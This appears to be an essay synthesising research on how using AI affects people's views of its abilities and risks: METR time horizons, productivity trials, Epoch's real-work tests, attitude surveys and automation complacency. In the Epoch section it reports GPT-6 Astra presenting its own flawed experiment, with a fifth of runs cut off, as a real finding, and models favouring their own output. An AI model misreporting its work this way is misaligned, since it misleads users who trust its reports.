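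How hard a task is for people is still a useful guide to how hard it is for AI, over a wide enough range of difficulty. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. It summarises the results as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that an agent is expected to complete half the time. This measure works only because agents generally fail more often on tasks that take people longer.

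Within a narrower range, how long a task takes people is a much weaker guide to whether AI can do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take thirty. A user who trusts an agent with five-minute jobs but not with half-hour ones may be making a distinction that has little to do with the agent's abilities.

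Newer systems are also uneven. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Lee reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A user who assumed that the system better at mathematics would also write better software would have been wrong. These scores do not show whether people have become better at predicting where AI will fail. Finding that out would require repeating the experiments of Vafa and colleagues and of Dreyfuss and Raux with current models.

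### Giving up after a mistake

People may also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between a statistical model and a human forecaster to predict outcomes such as how well business students would do. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

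But people do not distrust algorithms in general. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two papers are compatible, because Logg's participants had not first watched the algorithm make mistakes. People may begin with high expectations of a machine and quickly lose confidence when it falls short.

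Neither study closely matches how people use AI. When an AI agent makes an error in one job, that may reveal little about how it does its other jobs, whereas a forecasting formula has only one job and its past errors are a good guide to its future ones. Vafa and colleagues' results also don't show that people judge machines more harshly than humans, because nobody in their survey judged a human who gave the same wrong answers.

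Losing confidence in a system matters more if it makes people stop using it, because they then stop collecting evidence about it. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

When people give up on an AI system after an early failure, a group can underrate it even if each person remembers their own results accurately. Suppose that a system completes 80% of tasks, and that 1,000 people plan to try it on 20 tasks each but quit if the first one fails. About 200 will quit after seeing a success rate of 0%, and the other 800 will see an average success rate of 81%. The average over all 1,000 people is 65%. This is below the true 80% because those who continue usually see later failures that lower their estimate, while those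 who quit never see the successes that would raise theirs.

The 200 who quit would count as non-users in a survey. Users would think more highly of the system than non-users, partly because people with bad first results had quit. Comparing the two groups at one point in time would therefore exaggerate how much continued use improves people's opinions.

People who quit using AI can still learn about its abilities. Their employer may require them to use it, they may watch a colleague succeed with it, or they may read AI-written answers at the top of their search results. The hot stove effect should therefore be weaker for AI than for something people can avoid completely. But it also applies to single tasks. A programmer who once saw an agent get a database query wrong may use it every day for other work but never give it another query, and so never revise their opinion of how well it writes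 them.

Most people who quit using AI do so because of common mistakes, like wrong sums or broken code. Almost none of those who quit or those who stay will have seen a rare disaster, like an agent deleting a database, so this effect does not protect people from them.

### Feeling faster and being faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that it is hard for programmers to judge even whether AI saves them time. In this METR trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

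Developers in one study predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take 143 minutes with it, and the developers would believe it had taken 96.

Using AI therefore did almost nothing to correct the developers' expectations. One reason may be that they never did the same task both with and without AI, so they couldn't compare the times directly. They may also have mistaken easier work for faster work.

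The size of the slowdown was uncertain (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), and it doesn't apply to all programmers. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 96 Google engineers in which those with AI spent about 21% less time on a complex task, although this estimate was also imprecise. The Google engineers all did a task the researchers had set, while METR's developers worked on their own projects, where they already knew the code well and AI may have helped less.

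METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

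METR thinks these figures are probably too low because developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse to take part. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

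This selection kept people who would not give up AI out of METR's trial. The hot stove effect works in the opposite direction, because surveys of users miss people who have given up on AI. An estimate of what AI can do may therefore be too high or too low, depending on who took part in the study.

Developers may also be better at judging which tasks AI helps with than how much it helps overall. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an average speedup of 6%, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, though this difference comes from the same distorted sample.

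By late 2026, AI was probably saving some programmers and researchers much more time. Anthropic's staff were reportedly merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and from this Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. METR then studied Anthropic directly and, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed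 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions.

The first trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge what AI does for them while using it every day, though it does little to show that AI slows programmers down now.

### How quickly an impression goes out of date

A manager who read about the 2025 trial and still believes that AI slows programmers down is relying on outdated information. Users' impressions of AI can also become outdated, and users may be slower to doubt them because they come from experience.

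*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length of task that the best systems complete half the time grows about 3.2-fold in six months and about tenfold in a year. If a programmer decided in June which jobs were too long for an agent, the best agents in December could handle jobs about three times as long.

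A programmer who uses an AI agent daily will notice if it gets better at the jobs they already give it, but may not notice that it can now do jobs they stopped giving it. To keep their impressions up to date, users have to keep retrying tasks they expect the agent to fail, which takes time and is unsafe if the task involves a live database.

People who follow the measurements closely can also underestimate AI progress. On 14 January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. By 5 March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. She may have overcorrected. The 95% confidence interval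 for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in November Kinniment and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, close to Cotra's original forecast, although they used a new and harder set of tasks.

The exact horizons are uncertain partly because it is hard to estimate how long a task takes a person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The conclusion that impressions go out of date quickly depends on the doubling time, so it is more certain than any estimate of how long a task an agent can complete today.

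A threefold increase in task length does not mean that a system is three times as capable or reliable. Fithian's analysis implies that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was a much smaller step for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's horizon also describes tasks that an agent fails half the time, which is far too often for most work on a live database. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks.

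METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions, and a computer can check most of the answers. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, so a task that takes them two hours might take an experienced employee much less. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

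Progress on ordinary work may therefore be slower than the horizons suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated task lengths from benchmark scores and compared them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. These extrapolations are not METR's measurements, but the comparison suggests that a user's impression of how well AI does their own work may stay accurate for longer than the 3.6-month doubling time implies.

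Some impressions of AI's abilities should also stay accurate longer than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment that METR included in its November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, but judgment is harder to train this way. Someone who formed their view of AI a year ago by using it to write code therefore probably needs to revise that view more than someone who used it to choose research topics.

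### What careful testing adds

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, provide up-to-date results for many models, but users often find that a model with excellent scores disappoints them at work. To find out why, Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help.

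Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this does not mean AI can do 65% of the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

One failure shows why a casual user might be satisfied with flawed AI work. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the finished report might well have believed it. To find the mistake, someone had to examine the experiment's design and know how a sound experiment works.

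Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. That preference is a particular problem for users who ask a model to check its own output.

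Careful testing can also show that a model is better than people thought. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. These results come from a handful of tasks at one organisation with its own standards, so they don't establish what AI can do elsewhere.

Epoch learned more from these tests than an ordinary user would from the same number of tasks, because its staff set the requirements in advance and graded the work by hand. The programmer could do something similar by giving each new version of the agent the same set of tasks with known good answers and recording the results. This would give the programmer a more accurate and up-to-date view of the agent's common mistakes, but not of its rare ones, which would usually not show up in so few tasks.

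## Does using AI raise or lower perceived risk?

No study seems to have randomly assigned people to use an AI system, read about its dangers or do neither, and then asked them all the same questions. A few experiments assign people to use a chatbot or go without, another varies both what workers experience and what they read, and several studies question people before and after they start using AI. Surveys that compare users with non-users are far more common, but they are weaker evidence because the users chose to use AI rather than being assigned to it.

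### Experiments with ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment from July 2023 in which 1,041 working-age adults in the UK did three office tasks. They improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complex text. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

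People who used ChatGPT were no more likely than the other participants to expect that technology, or someone better at using it, would replace them. They were more likely to see AI as good for themselves and for society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit its use. These results contradicted the researchers' predictions that users would fear more for their jobs and think worse of AI.

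The result about humanity is the strangest of these, because improving an email provides almost no evidence on whether AI could threaten humanity. The affect heuristic would explain it if a useful half-hour with AI improved people's overall feeling about it. Using an ordinary, helpful tool may also have reassured people who had imagined something more sinister, but everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, so many of them probably knew what it was like. Participants answered the questions in the same session as the tasks, so the experiment did not measure how long the change lasted.

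Users also gave more support to progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the political left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to gain from AI themselves but thought other people would lose out through no fault of their own. If so, using ChatGPT did not change how users perceived their personal risk, but it lowered their perception of one societal risk and drew their attention to another. The researchers had predicted the shift in policy preferences, but they expected users to support these policies out of fear for their own jobs.

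An experiment from early 2023 found that using AI can increase worry about work. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, paid 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and data analysts, to do two writing tasks typical of their occupations. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and could use it on the second. The others signed up for Overleaf, a document editor, so that both groups had to open an account. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised the quality by 18%.

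The professionals who had access to ChatGPT became both more concerned and more excited about AI's future effects on their occupations, and their overall optimism rose by 0.2 standard deviations. The rise in both concern and excitement fits poorly with the affect heuristic, which predicts that people who see more benefit will see less risk. It makes sense as a response to evidence, because a grant writer who watches a chatbot draft an application in minutes learns about both the benefits and the risks of AI for their work.

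That may also be why concern rose in this experiment but not in the British one. Noy and Zhang's participants saw ChatGPT do tasks from their own jobs, and 68% of those who got access to it had never used it before. The British participants did generic tasks and already had accounts. The questions also differed, and people can be concerned about how AI will change their occupation without thinking it will replace them.

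Both the concern and the excitement had disappeared two weeks later, and they were still absent after two months. Noy and Zhang concluded that these were short-lived reactions to a first encounter. The follow-ups are weaker evidence about continued use, because the gap in use between the two groups had narrowed. During the experiment, the share of people using ChatGPT differed by at least 60 percentage points. Two weeks later, 34% of the first group and 18% of the second had used it at work in the past week, a difference of only 16 points. If optimism came from current use, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would have shrunk to about 0.05, far too small to detect with 453 people. A first session therefore seems to have no lasting effect on worry, but months of use might.

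*Dear Diary* (Butler, 2024) combined a randomised trial with a three-week diary study at a large software company, and found that regular use of AI coding tools made developers rate them as more useful and more enjoyable. Of the participants, 66% noticed a change in their feelings about their work. Some felt enthusiastic, while others became more aware that they had to keep up with the technology. Usefulness ratings measure perceived capability, so they don't show whether the developers thought the tools were safe.

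### An algorithm as boss, and a text about AI

The experiment closest to the full comparison began in February 2023 with American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The workers first said how much they supported having algorithms instead of people make decisions in various areas of public policy. The researchers then offered them one of two eight-minute jobs. One paid $1 for cataloguing short texts, and the other, which sounded more prestigious, paid $3 for rating comments.

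The researchers randomly varied three things: whether an algorithm or a member of staff assigned the jobs, whether the worker got the better or the worse job, and whether the texts in the job contained optimistic predictions about AI, pessimistic ones, or comments about the fashion industry. Several days later, the workers answered the policy questions again in a survey that seemed to come from a different employer.

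Having an algorithm as a boss changed how people worked, including how much time they spent and how good the work was, but had no detectable effect on their support for AI in public policy. The texts they read did shift their views toward what the texts said, even when it contradicted their earlier opinions, and the change was still there days later.

This result is evidence against the idea that experience affects people more than description does, but the comparison favored description. The workers experienced only one decision, about an eight-minute job, and did not operate the algorithm or see a series of its successes and failures. They read about AI's effects on society, which is much closer to the policy questions than a job assignment is, and they had to pay attention because their job was to classify what they read. The study also measured support for a policy, which depends on fairness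 and expected benefits as well as on risk.

Still, the pattern fits the impersonal impact hypothesis, which predicts that reports shape people's judgments about society and personal experience does not. The British experiment fits less well, because half an hour of use did change what people thought about society and humanity. However, the two experiments asked their questions at different times. If the British participants' change of mind faded as quickly as the American professionals' concern did, a survey several days later might have missed it.

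### Before and after people start

A second group of studies follows the same people over time, without random assignment. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026), the most relevant of these to a workplace, describes an eight-week pilot in which employees of a state transportation department used AI assistants for routine office work. Their concerns about accuracy and privacy fell, while their concerns about jobs and skills rose.

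Average trust in the assistants barely changed, partly because employees moved in opposite directions. Those who became keener on AI also came to trust it more and find it more useful. Some of those who were most enthusiastic at the start became less keen and trusted it less. People can therefore learn a good deal even when the average barely changes, especially if they begin with very different expectations.

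*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey in which people also came to see AI as more reliable. But they rated their data as less safe, with the average falling from 5.5 in the second wave to 4.9 in the third. The two studies' findings on privacy therefore differ.

Feedback may explain the difference. Users often find out whether an answer was right, so people with similar tools should come to similar views of accuracy. They almost never find out what happened to the text they typed in, so their opinions on privacy have to come from other sources, such as an employer's assurances or the news. The transportation staff were using tools their employer had approved, which may have reassured them, although there is no way to confirm this from the study.

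*Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023), a much smaller study, describes a pilot lesson in which about 20 students learned to write instructions for ChatGPT and explored its limits. Afterwards they saw AI as less of a threat, both to practical things such as jobs and safety and to people's sense of what makes humans distinctive. Their average rating of the threat to human distinctiveness fell from 4.08 to 3.57, about a third of a standard deviation. Because the students were taught about ChatGPT while using it, the study can't show whether the teaching or the use reassured them.

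None of these studies had a comparison group that went without AI, which matters because opinion about AI changes for everyone at once as new models and incidents reach the news. A Danish panel shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison could be. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2024, 5,899 people answered questions about the use of AI in healthcare. In 2024 they also reported whether they had used ChatGPT.

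*ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI* reports that overall attitudes became slightly more cautious between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. But people who had used ChatGPT were less likely to answer "don't know" in 2024, and users who had been undecided in 2022 were more likely than undecided non-users to now see benefits. The overall shift is therefore not evidence that using ChatGPT made people more cautious, since users were more favourable than non-users who had given the same answer in 2022.

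Even this comparison does not prove that ChatGPT changed anyone's mind. The researchers adjusted for many differences between users and non-users, but two people who said "don't know" in 2022 may have been leaning in different directions, and the one who leaned towards AI was probably quicker to try it. Women, older people and people with less education were also less likely to move from uncertainty to seeing benefits.

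### Why users worry less in surveys

People who are less worried about AI may be more likely to use it. If so, users will be less worried than non-users even if using AI has no effect on worry. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are worried, that 30% of the worried and 70% of the unworried use AI, and that nobody changes their mind. Then 150 of the 500 users are worried, and 350 of the 500 non-users. A survey would show that 30% of users and 70% of non-users are worried, which a careless reader would mistake for evidence that using AI reassures people.

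Some researchers instead treat worry as a reason for using or avoiding AI. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) combines four questions about AI's societal risks into one score and tests whether it predicts who uses generative AI at least once a week, separately for men and women and for different generations. Such a correlation could also arise because using AI reduces worry. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need to know whether the worry or the use came first, or to assign some people to use AI.

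This doubt applies to one of the most detailed surveys of familiarity with AI. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) analysed surveys of 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, which asked how much people supported self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery, autonomous cyber defence and autonomous weapons. The 2020 survey also scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, based on reported use and two knowledge questions.

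People with high familiarity scores were more supportive than people with low scores, by 9% for vehicles, 10% for surgery and 6% for cyber defence. Familiarity was not significantly related to support for weapons. Only 46 of the 1,000 people scored 4 or 5, so the estimates for the most familiar group are based on few people.

Use of AI explained these results better than knowledge of it did. People who reported using AI at home or at work were more supportive of autonomous vehicles and surgery, while those who answered the knowledge questions correctly were not. This suggests that experience matters more than description, though the knowledge questions may have been too hard. People who used AI at home or at work were also more supportive of autonomous weapons, although the combined score was not linked to support for them. Everyday use of AI probably taught these people little about weapons,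 but a general liking for technology would explain both their use and their support.

The survey also asked about taxi apps, on the theory that people who already let someone else drive will be more willing to let a machine do it. Of the 564 people who had never used such an app before the pandemic, 42% supported autonomous vehicles, compared with 63% of the 234 who had used one a few times a year. Support was no higher among people who used the apps every week than among these occasional riders. If riding built support, it should have been higher among the weekly riders, so the difference may again lie in who takes up new services. But willingness to ride in an autonomous vehicle kept rising with use, from 50% among the occasional riders to 64% among the 33 people who rode a few times a week.

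The paper's title states that familiarity breeds contempt as well as trust, because people may resist giving up a task they are used to doing themselves. The evidence that it breeds contempt is weak. People with a driving licence were slightly less supportive of autonomous vehicles than those without one (2.37 against 2.52 on a four-point scale), but the difference was not statistically significant, and only 123 people had no licence. Autonomous surgery also got no more support than autonomous vehicles, although nearly everyone already leaves surgery to somebody else.

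People were also less willing to ride in an autonomous vehicle than to support such vehicles in general (2.19 versus 2.41 in 2020). Pew found the reverse for AI as a whole, with more Americans expecting harm to society than to themselves. The difference is probably because passengers in a driverless car face the danger themselves.

Horowitz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with more direct familiarity with autonomous vehicles were more likely to consider them safe. Familiarity may have reassured them, but people who are frightened of driverless cars are also unlikely to ride in one. Even if riding does reassure people, twenty uneventful trips provide almost no evidence of how often these cars kill someone.

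### Errors, jobs, misuse and catastrophe

Whether using AI raises or lowers perceived risk depends on the type of harm. Studies of people who start using AI, at work and elsewhere, mostly suggest that they become less concerned about everyday errors. They may be responding correctly to improving tools, or they may be getting used to mistakes or failing to notice them.

Warnings during use can raise perceived risk. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that warns people about AI's risks while they talk to a chatbot. The researchers expected the warnings to reduce both how often people thought the chatbot was correct and how much they trusted it. After the week with warnings, people rated the answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots did not change. Participants may have applied the warnings to particular answers while basing their overall trust on everything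 they knew, most of it from before the study. The comparison is also imperfect. People's first ratings covered the preceding month and their second covered only the period with warnings, and everyone received the warnings, so there was no control group.

People who use AI more tend to be more afraid that it will take jobs. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that, among surveyed users of Claude, the company's chatbot, those whose work AI had sped up most were also more concerned that it would displace workers. People early in their careers and people in occupations more exposed to AI were also more concerned. A survey of US workers found that those who used generative AI more at work were more afraid of losing their jobs to it, even within the same group of occupations.

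People whose jobs AI does well have a reason both to use it and to fear it. This can make users more fearful than non-users, even though fear alone should lead people to avoid AI. A translator who saves three hours a day with AI has better evidence of what it could do to the profession than a plumber who has never needed it. The fear may still be excessive, since the research on US workers found no evidence that generative AI had reduced job openings in exposed occupations, although workers may have been thinking of future losses.

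Job loss is also what the public fears most, whether or not people have seen AI do their work. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 for the first wave of its Public Record survey. It found that 64% feared job losses from AI and 56% feared that people would come to depend on it for thinking. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 US adults. Overall sentiment about AI scored 42 out of 100, and people expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs.

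People's fear of AI misuse has little to do with their own use of AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports how concerned Americans were about eight possible effects of AI. They worried most that someone would use realistic fake photos and audio to manipulate an election. Almost 40% were extremely concerned about this, and another 18% were very concerned. The second-greatest worry was AI-generated calls or messages that trick people into giving up personal information, which left just over half very or extremely concerned. Fewer than 30% felt that way about robots that care for the elderly.

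The programmer will not learn much about either of the top two harms from using an agent. People encounter these harms as targets, and they may not notice a good fake even when they see it. Someone who makes convincing pictures with AI for fun may realise how easily others could make damaging ones, so using AI could raise this fear. Separate figures for users and non-users would help test this, but an experiment would be better.

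Evidence is scarcest on catastrophic risk. The British experiment found that people who used ChatGPT were less inclined to see AI as a threat to humanity, and that is close to the only randomised result on the question. Experts disagree about a related question, which is how much people can infer from the fact that today's AI systems mostly seem nice. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a November 2026 debate in which Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who both forecast AI progress, disagreed about this when discussing future systems that would far outnumber and outthink people.

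A user's sessions with a polite AI are part of that evidence. They show how current systems behave when they have limited power and a person can switch them off. The sessions are somewhat reassuring if the good behaviour comes from values that developers will manage to preserve, but much less so if it depends on those limits. Even many more sessions under the same limits would not help to show which explanation is right.

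### Present abilities and future ones

Much of the disagreement about AI risk concerns systems that nobody has used yet. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, describe AI as "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". If they are right, two people can agree on everything they have seen AI do and still hold opposite views of its danger, because one judges it by this week's results and the other by the trend.

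*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares two surveys from August 2026, one of US adults and one of staff at Anthropic, who build and use AI every day. The two groups answered mostly the same questions. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing an everyday email to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. The groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different expectations for 2030.

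| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover only employed US adults, and the last row covers only those who use AI at work. A Korean summary of the research by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, gives the samples as 10,980 US adults from an online panel and 1,334 staff.

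If daily use strongly raised perceived capability, the staff should have rated present systems as more capable than the public did. The two groups mostly agreed, which suggests that people can learn what AI does now without using it all day. However, between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left these answers out. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. The remaining public respondents felt able to judge, so they may resemble the staff more than the public as a whole does.

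Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues therefore doubted that the two groups disagreed about how the labour market works. They pointed instead to the groups' different experiences of AI's capabilities, such as the much larger time savings that staff reported.

Experience using AI is a plausible cause, but the staff differ from the public in several other ways. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for jobs at AI companies. Once hired, they hear about results before outsiders do, work with others who expect rapid progress, and have a stake in the company's success. The surveys cannot separate these influences from the effect of using AI.

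Staff may also have experience that most users lack. A person who uses one model for a few months learns roughly what it can do, but not how fast models are improving. Someone who has worked with every new model for three years has seen the rate of improvement, which a forecast for 2030 depends on. The public may learn about that rate from news reports. When the polling company repeated the survey with 7,613 US adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. Few people can have changed their use of AI much in those weeks, so news is a more likely reason for the increase, if it is more than a difference between the two samples.

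Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind shows in more detail how reports can do this. Early in 2026, Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published that November, he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

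Patel attributes much of the change to how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics where AI does best. Researchers can try large numbers of ideas, many borrowed from neighbouring fields, and measure which ones make training cheaper or models better. They care less than mathematicians do about why an idea works.

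The essay's other evidence also comes from reports, including METR's assessment of Anthropic, and a person could not learn any of it by using a chatbot. Over one summer, OpenAI's heaviest internal users went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. Anthropic said Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

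Patel uses AI every day, but the experience has not persuaded him that it can do most jobs. For a year and a half, he has argued that models are less productive than they could be because they lack some basic abilities to learn. Reports of progress changed his forecast but did not overturn his view of current models. His essay is one person's account of his own reasoning about when AI will become very capable, so it does not show whether such reports also make people expect more harm.

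Forecasters still disagree despite the reports. In the November debate, Erdil put the chance at about 20% that an intelligence explosion (very fast progress that results when AI improves AI) would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. The two agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan. But Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

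Ordinary use would do little to bring their estimates closer. Under Bayes' theorem, moving someone from 20% to 50% takes evidence that is four times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it isn't. A productive afternoon with a coding agent is about equally likely either way. A report that a laboratory has doubled its pace of research is better evidence, though someone who expects progress to slow later can accept the report and keep a low estimate.

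In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a comment on his essay from a reader named Jim, who asks whether Patel has a real job in which he uses AI every day. Jim says that he does, and that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel replies that he also uses AI daily and agrees that it cannot yet take over white-collar work in general. Jim's observation may well be accurate, but it would count against the forecast only if his job resembled AI research in relevant ways, such as how quickly a computer can check whether an idea has worked.

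## Rare failures that users and evaluators have not met

A programmer who has used a coding agent for six months without a disaster may have a safe agent or may have been lucky. The programmer may also have missed a failure, because people check a system less carefully once it has worked well for a while. The companies and institutes that test AI systems see far more results than one user does and examine them more closely, but they may not have seen the rarest failures either.

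### Less checking after a run of successes

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less after it has worked reliably. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first evidence that it makes people perform worse. In their experiment, people supervised an automated system whose reliability either stayed constant or varied, and some of them had other tasks to do at the same time. After about 20 minutes, people with other tasks were much worse at detecting failures if the system's reliability had been constant than if it had varied. People who only had to monitor the system detected failures very well in both cases.

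The automation in that experiment failed repeatedly, whereas an agent may delete a database only once. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman studied how well people notice one failure in a 30-minute session. More people noticed the failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both in a simple monitoring task and in a complex one done alongside other work. People who did only the complex monitoring task noticed it equally often in both periods.

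Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not prevent it.

People who use AI agents usually have competing tasks, because they give an agent a long job so they can do something else. But participants in these experiments had to notice a fault as it happened, while a programmer can review finished code at any time. The results therefore apply best to agents that act on live systems, where a mistake may be impossible to undo by the time anyone looks.

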